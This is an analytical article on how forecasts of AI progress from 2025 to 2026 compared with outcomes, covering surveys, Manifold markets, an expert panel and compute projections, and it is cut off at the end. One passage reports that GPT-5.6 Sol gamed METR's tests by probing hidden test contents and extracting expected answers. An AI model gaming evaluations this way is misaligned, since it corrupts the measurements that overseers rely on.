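In 2025, forecasters also had substantial reasons to expect later dates. 80,000 Hours gives two that came from experience with reasoning models. First, training on checkable problems had made the models much better at mathematics and code, but the improvement hadn't carried over to messier work such as organising an event. Second, more than two thirds of the gain seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money on every question and can't keep growing at the same rate without far more chips.

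Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gives a different reason for caution. It expects full automation of research engineering to come substantially more than a year after an AI can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. A forecaster who accepts only this argument might enter the same date on Metaculus as one who accepts the other two.

Wiblin, who wrote the 80,000 Hours account, partly withdrew the point about cost in July 2026. A Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks had found that AI models were completing increasingly long tasks at a steady 3% or so of the cost of a person. Models were thinking for much longer mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs. Wiblin also credits Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, with making agents useful about a year earlier than expected. Because of this, fast-growing revenue and other evidence,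 Wiblin now expects AGI about a year sooner than before.

The Metaculus median moved later in 2025 even though measured progress had sped up. By Wiblin's reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, capabilities grew two to three times as fast after September 2024 as before, and the faster pace continued through 2025. But after o3, many forecasters had expected reasoning models to become useful for almost everything, so rapid progress that fell short of that could still justify a later date. In February 2026, after the mood had reversed, 80,000 Hours judged that the swing towards calm had probably gone too far and that the new excitement was probably going too far as well.

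The past direction of a median is not a guide to its next move. A forecaster who expects to hold an earlier date next year, even without new evidence, should adopt that date now. In a comment on Leong's 2023 post, one reader fitted a straight line to the median for general AI and found it coming nearer by 5.5 years per year. At that rate, the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line through only the forecasts made since the start of 2022 gave 31 October 2023. Three weeks after the October 2025 date, the median was June 2033.

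## Year-end questions on benchmarks and revenue: surveys and Manifold markets

Year-end questions resolve within twelve months, while questions about general AI may stay open for years, so year-end questions give much better evidence of how well anyone forecasts AI. AI Digest's survey for 2025 included eleven year-end questions, and ten now have answers.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its posts on X and its monthly newsletter, so they already followed AI closely. Epoch AI counts 421 respondents. Of these, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of that group had five years or less.

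Half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety. A broader sample of AI professionals might have made better or worse forecasts.

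Five questions were about benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Four were about OpenAI's "preparedness framework", which the company uses to rate how dangerous its models are in several areas, from low to critical. The last two were about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who tell the pollster Gallup that computers or technology are the country's most important problem.

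| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | low | 60% | yes |
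| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | medium | 30% | yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises to medium | low | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | medium | 40% | OpenAI abolished the category |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, partly by luck. The RE-Bench outcome is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models, which were not tested, might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 were too low and later ones were too high, so the overall median fell in between.

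### Where the forecasts missed

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents wrote that the tasks looked hard, but they didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But Anthropic did publish its result, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up.

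Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies compete for the top score, and that scores rise quickly once they reach the middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI still considers these good arguments and can't fully explain why scores fell short. Faulty problems are an unlikely cause, since they seem to make up only 5% to 10% of the set. In Epoch AI's own tests, models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

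The OSWorld outcome is less certain than the table suggests. The survey's organisers first recorded 66.3% and later revised this to 72.6%. The benchmark's maintainers also keep changing the tasks. A July 2025 update altered most of them, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so a score from December isn't strictly comparable with one from the previous January.

On the three risk questions that have answers, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The largest error was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where many respondents argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but OpenAI's "high" level also covers models that help people with only basic training create a known kind of threat, and GPT-5.2 appears to have met that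 condition. The answers also depended on OpenAI's decisions about its own framework, from which it removed persuasion in April 2025.

Revenue was the largest miss overall. The survey page gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the page, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion. The outdated number therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

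Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but this probably explains little. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used annualised revenue and two clearly used the yearly total. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, did misread the question, but says in the blog Planned Obsolescence that this made no difference because the $17 billion forecast came from multiplying the starting figure on the page. Cotra still came third in the survey, which shows how common the forecasting error was.

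Forecasters who could revise their answers during the year did much better. Metaculus' copy of the survey question, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), had a median forecast of $17.5 billion in March 2025. By August the median had risen to $29.9 billion, within 2% of the outcome. Only 13 people had taken part, but by then they could read reports of how fast the companies were growing.

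Public concern about AI rose much less than respondents expected. Those who gave the highest forecasts, above 5%, thought that job losses and worries about safety would push AI up the list of national problems. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most* used the average of the last four months of Gallup polls as its answer, so a sudden jump was unlikely to change the result much.

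### Were respondents too sure of themselves?

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and more than a third gave a usable one. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges would contain the outcome. The actual share was 86% to 87% for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. It was 77% for FrontierMath, 73% for public concern, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue.

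The average over the seven questions is 77%, so respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been. But this is weak evidence, because a surprise such as the growth in revenue makes most people's ranges miss together. Hundreds of ranges on seven questions therefore provide little more evidence than seven ranges would.

People who expected human-level AI early did about as well as people who expected it late. On the benchmark questions, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and the rest had a mean of +0.059, where higher is better. This gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

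AI Futures Project notes that, naively, accurate benchmark forecasts from a group whose median date is 2030 suggest the world is on track for 2030. The equal scores are a reason to doubt this. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI decades later if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as an example. The survey tested predictions of benchmark scores, not the main dispute over what those scores mean.

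Two of the AI Futures Project's own staff also overestimated progress on the benchmarks where they did worst relative to other forecasters. Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth, did worst on SWE-bench Verified. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st and did worst on RE-Bench.

### A forecast from a fitted curve

A few weeks after the survey closed, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks. Its two-step statistical model relies on Elo ratings, a system also used in chess. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

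In the first step, the researchers drew a straight line through the ratings of the best models at each release date. In the second, they fitted an S-curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

z = c·t + d

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·z + b))

Here t is the release date, z the rating and y the score, and the other letters stand for numbers fitted to the data. (For RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1, they stretched the curve to a maximum of 1.67.)

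Because the rating rises in a straight line over time, the final forecast is still an S-curve when plotted against release date. Using ratings helps because the second step can include every model with a score, while a curve fitted directly to record scores has only a few points. Pimpale and colleagues tested this on 38 older models by fitting the curves to early releases and predicting later ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points with the ratings and 12.5 without them. An intermediate measure built from several benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but many of the newest models lacked the scores needed to calculate it.

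They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and two for Cybench. In each pair, one forecast assumes a simple agent, meaning a model with a few basic tools and at most 50 messages, and the other assumes the best publicly released agents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified and the best public one solved 62%.

| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best public agents | AI Digest median | Outcome |
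|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcomes are record scores, so they should be compared with the forecasts for the best agents. On the first two benchmarks, the curve and the crowd made nearly the same forecasts, with similar errors. On RE-Bench, the crowd was far more accurate. The researchers had RE-Bench results for only eight models, from tests in which METR had made little effort to draw out each model's best performance. Their curve reached 1.0, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An AI passed that level in late 2025, near the early end of the interval.

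Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, but the SWE-bench Verified forecast for the best agents was too high, even though it did not account for reasoning models.

### The 2026 survey and Cotra's forecasts

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. Some questions are about the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the doubling time of METR's time horizon, and the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems. Others are about company revenue, uplift, and whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

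Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has the final say on how the capability questions resolve. Lifland also decided how the 2025 questions resolved and chose the scoring method, and so stayed anonymous on that year's leaderboard.

The 2026 rules cap an AI system's computing bill at what people would earn for reaching the same score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems. The organisers add up the human cost of the 60 cheapest problems. For the 40 problems the model failed, they add 40 times the cost of the most expensive of those 60. If the 60 cost $100 each on average and the most expensive cost $200, the limit is $14,000. This stops a company from setting a record by spending enormous amounts on computing, but it also means that the score on a public leaderboard may not be the one used to answer the question.

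Cotra published forecasts for several of the same quantities in mid-January. The ranges below run from the 20th to the 80th percentile.

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Level at the time | Cotra's median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Top ECI score | 154 | 169 | none given |
| Combined annualised revenue | $30.5bn | $110bn | $60bn to $300bn |
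| Public concern (Gallup) | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |

The ECI forecast extends the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. Cotra describes the revenue forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion.

Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast was much too low. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if a horizon that long could be measured.

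The 12-hour estimate alone would not have justified such a large change, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end was barely above the figure for the previous record holder, Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra also noted that of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months.

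Traders had been cautious too. In December 2025, the prices on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* implied a median of about nine hours for models released by the end of August, which Opus 4.6 passed in February.

### How a Manifold market sets its price

Manifold users trade with play money called mana. A share pays 1 mana if its outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.30 mana corresponds to a 30% chance. Each market holds a pool of YES and NO shares and a formula sets the price, so users can trade without waiting for someone to take the other side.

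In the simplest version of the formula, the number of YES shares in the pool multiplied by the number of NO shares stays constant. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total. Suppose the pool holds 100 of each, so the price is 50%. When a trader spends 50 mana on YES, the market converts the mana into 50 shares of each kind and adds them to the pool, which then holds 150 of each. The trader then receives YES shares from the pool until the product is back at 10,000. This leaves 66.7 YES shares in the pool, so the trader gets 83.3 and the price rises to 69%.

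With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the same 50 mana would have moved the price only to 52.4%. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can profit by moving it towards the right value, so prices tend to improve as more people trade. When the pool is small and few people watch the market, one person's trade can move the price a long way.

Some creators settle their markets by personal judgment. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes the statement "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025". Another statement was about whether OpenAI's GPT-4o model would remain free. The creator first told traders it was still available, then realised this was true only for paying subscribers and settled on NO. One trader objected that the creator should have cancelled the bets, because the model hadn't been free at the start of the year either and so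 couldn't "remain" free.

### Two markets in March 2026

Manifold has a set of markets that copy the 2026 survey's questions and rules, with Lifland as the judge. Each divides the possible answers into ranges, or buckets, and traders set a price for each one. These were the prices on 25 March 2026 for Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*:

| Top ECI score in 2026 | Price | Running total |
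|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 155 to 160 | 4% | 5.8% |
| 160 to 165 | 11% | 16.8% |
| 165 to 170 | 21% | 37.8% |
| 170 to 175 | 29% | 66.8% |
| 175 to 180 | 19% | 85.8% |
| 180 to 185 | 7% | 92.8% |
| 185 or more | 7% | 99.8% |

The running total passes 50% roughly two fifths of the way through the 170 to 175 bucket (about 12 of its 29 percentage points), so the median is about 172. Traders therefore expected slightly faster progress than Cotra had in January.

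The other market is Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* On 8 March, its prices were 18% for less than 3 months, 18% for 3 to 3.5, 17% for 3.5 to 4 and 17% for 4 to 4.5, with the rest on longer times. The same method gives a median of about 3.9 months. Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours implied a doubling time of five to six months.

The organisers take every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, plot the logarithm of its time horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the line's slope. Because the line is fitted to several models, one odd measurement has less effect on the answer. One trader calculated that if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6, the answer would be 3.7 months. The median forecast of 3.9 months therefore implied that the recent pace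 would roughly continue.

If the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months from Opus 4.5's level of about five hours, it will reach about 40 hours after a year. METR considers its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, so traders also had to guess whether it would publish usable numbers at all.

METR (2026) had already changed its measurements once, four days after the survey closed, by introducing a larger set of tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. One trader pointed out that the new tasks raised the figures for late 2025, which makes later growth look slower. The survey's rules allow such changes, but respondents had based their forecasts on the old figures.

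### How the forecasts have fared since

Progress in mathematics was much faster than traders expected. The record on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 18.8% in December 2025. In February 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* implied a median of about 64% for the end of the year, with a 13% chance of a score of 80% or more. By 16 June, traders in the broader Manifold market on AI in 2026 put the chance of a score that high at 98.9%. That market doesn't have the survey's spending limit, but the limit alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

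The Epoch Capabilities Index rose more slowly. Claude Fable 5 set the record in June with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani (2026). The record had risen seven points in seven months. At that pace it would reach about 168 by the end of December, close to Cotra's 169 and four points below the market's median. Cotra had calculated that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath's easier tiers. In June the top ECI score was only 161, but traders were already 99% sure of a score of at least 80% on those tiers, so progress in mathematics had outpaced the general index.

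These differences of a few points are smaller than the uncertainty in the index. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder at the start of the year, a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is wider than the market's five-point buckets.

In June, the market probability of a time horizon above 20 hours was 96%. Cotra's first forecast had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and a median of 24, so exceeding 20 hours was close to an even bet in January.

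Revenue again grew faster than forecasters expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Cotra's median forecast for December, which also includes xAI, was only $5 billion higher. The two companies' revenue had roughly doubled from $55 billion in about four months. At that pace, it would reach around $200 billion in December, nearly twice Cotra's median but still within the range.

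The companies were also too cautious. According to investor reports cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic projected that its revenue would grow fourfold or less in 2026. Its annualised revenue had already grown about sevenfold by the end of July. Adding the companies' revenues together mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Additional cloud sales by Anthropic therefore raise the total by more than the same sales by OpenAI would.

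Forecasts of public opinion depend heavily on the choice of poll. Cotra expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by 4 percentage points at the end of 2026, based on a poll by David Shor. In April, prices on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* implied that people who see more drawbacks would outnumber those who see more benefits by about 14 points in a YouGov poll. Both forecasts can come true because the polls use different wording.

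### How much the prices are worth

Few people trade in these markets. By late March, the ECI market had 24 traders, who had exchanged about 20,000 mana, and the doubling-time market had 63 traders and about 41,000 mana. More than a quarter of that second total matches a single order in January, when one trader put 12,000 mana against a doubling time of less than three months. The market probability of that outcome rose from 7% at the time to 18% by 8 March.

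Some traders also misunderstood the question. One divided 19 hours by 4 hours 49 minutes, took the base-2 logarithm and got 1.98, then wondered whether the doubling time was less than three months. Another trader explained that 1.98 is the number of doublings in a year, so the doubling time would be about six months. Better-informed traders quickly profit from such mistakes and correct the price in a busy market, but a wrong price can last longer in a market with a few dozen people and play money.

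The markets aren't independent of the survey either. Traders reminded each other in the comments to fill in AI Digest's form before the January deadline, so some people probably contributed to both. Agreement between a survey median and a Manifold price is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

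## Expert panels and superforecasters

AI Digest and Manifold accept forecasts from anyone, and most of their participants already follow AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its panel and surveys the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026, the panel's experts gave 2050 as their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), twenty years later than the Metaculus date for general AI. The experts used a much stricter definition, but the panel has also underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, where definitions matter far less.

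### Who sits on the panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, runs for three years with a monthly survey, called a wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies, so many of them don't build AI systems. The institute asks all three groups the same questions and publishes each group's median. Comparing the accuracy of experts and superforecasters should show whether knowledge of the field or general forecasting skill matters more.

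Metaculus medians can move because new people join, a problem that a fixed panel avoids. A fixed panel also provides a record of each member's forecasts. The first wave was in summer 2025, so the panel will still be running when questions about 2026 and 2027 resolve, but will have ended before those about 2030 do.

The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported the answers to one early question. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" and everyone else something slower would also answer 23%, despite thinking that rapid progress almost certainly wouldn't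 happen. The institute corrected its report and launch post after readers objected.

### What has to happen by 2050

Wave 8, in April and May 2026, had a better-worded question about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

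Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, and then gave the year, assuming this happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats two medians as if they came from one person. The forecast event is a majority vote by the panel, so any delay between building the system and convincing the panel makes the date later.

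| Median or mean forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | |
| Best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Mean impact level by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Mean impact level by 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

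### A forecast nearly overtaken before the survey closed

When Wave 8 opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two medians.

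These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. For most tasks, METR estimates how long a person takes by averaging the times of people who succeeded, ignoring those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would put Mythos Preview at 4 to 4.6 hours, above all three medians. The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

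Mythos Preview still had the highest 80% figure on METR's public list in August, although stronger models had come out by then. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably still couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that the capabilities that matter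 for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The question about an eight-hour horizon may be hard to settle for the same reason. On METR's curve with k = 1, an eight-hour horizon at 80% success corresponds to a 32-hour horizon at 50%, which is twice the 16-hour limit of METR's current tasks.

The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, but reaching eight hours sometime in 2030 would then require doubling only every two and a half to three and a quarter years. Either the experts expect a sharp slowdown from January 2027, or many of them answered the second question without checking it against the first. The superforecasters' dates imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months from Mythos Preview's level,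 it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

### Nine months of changing views

Waves 1 and 8 included a question about where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on the "Technological Richter Scale". Nate Silver, a writer on forecasting, devised it to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are a level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is a level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is a level 9. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

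The average rose by 0.20 of a level among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, as the table shows, and barely moved among the public. The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times, so the rise can't be due to newcomers, though people who dropped out might have changed their minds differently. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

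Over the nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level. Another 11% lowered it by more than one level, even though the period included the new coding agents and the Mythos results.

### AI research and the companies doing it

The institute designed Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, around the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. These are some of the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*:

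| Question | Recent level | Experts' median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | about 7% | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | 7.8% at the end of 2040 |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2m | $20m at the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 GW in 2024 | 92 GW at the end of 2030 |
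| Three companies worth $10bn each with five or fewer staff | none | end of 2032 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard section, matching the experts' median forecast for 2030 five years early. A reader pointed out that this section then had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems, and a few lucky answers could change the score a lot. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while the best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole error, since the record had reached 53%, or eight problems, by the end of 2025 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

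Panelists also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. A quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly double the experts' median. For company value per employee in 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more, and so was unsure whether it would rise or fall. All three groups gave the tiny $10 billion companies a 5% chance of existing by the end of 2027.

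These questions cover developments that might accompany faster AI research, but none measures its speed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the institute, came closer with questions about a threefold speed-up of AI progress, but it surveyed only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters.

### Waves on forecasting, risks and benefits

Wave 5 included a question about when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the institute's blog summary left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

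Two survey waves in mid-2026 covered the consequences of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

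For many questions in these waves, experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They expect Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026 with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. They put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Wave 10, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, includes an estimate that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026.

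### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran an earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

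| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam-style questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuaLITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the olympiad standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this about a 1-in-43 chance and experts a 1-in-12 chance. The four misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the speed at which language models then improved surprised nearly everyone. Even so, experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did.

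By Wave 8, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did on the questions about AGI and time horizons, a reversal of the earlier order. They may have learned from their earlier errors, although some of the superforecasters had changed and so had the questions.

### Do panels lean too heavily on the past?

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, argues that almost everyone on it underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's volunteers had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 at least half a year before Todd's forecast, so knowing the benchmarks well seems to have helped more than eminence did.

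The panel's superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. By contrast, Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. Todd also forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, and in October still thought that was on track.

Todd traces the forecasts that were too low to two personal mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how quickly low benchmark scores can multiply. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

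A wider survey was off by even more. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Past rates become an even worse guide if AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Wave 8 closed six months before METR published this, so its panelists couldn't have considered it.

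Defenders of the panel's late AGI date usually argue that groups naming 2027 or soon after are predicting something much easier. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) centres on the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That definition covers one occupation at one company, whereas the panel's AGI must outperform strong professionals in every office job, including law, management and medicine, and most of the panel must agree that it does. A person could consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI in the 2040s.

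This defence doesn't apply to the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, FrontierMath or the eight-hour time horizon, which concern measured scores. It also doesn't easily explain a gap of two decades. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, but found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. If AI's horizon in some occupation were a thousand times shorter than in software, closing that gap would take ten doublings, or about six years at one doubling every seven months. An expert who forecasts 2050 must therefore expect progress to slow a great deal, or believe that many jobs depend on things METR's tasks leave out, such as dealing with other people and work that can't be graded automatically.

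## Projections of training compute for 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI projects training compute by fitting a growth rate to past models, then checking whether there will be enough chips, power, data and money for the growth to continue. If compute grows at that rate from GPT-4 onwards, the largest training run at the end of 2026 will use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run known to outsiders used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although at least one data centre could now do ten times as much in 100 days.

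### How Epoch AI makes its projections

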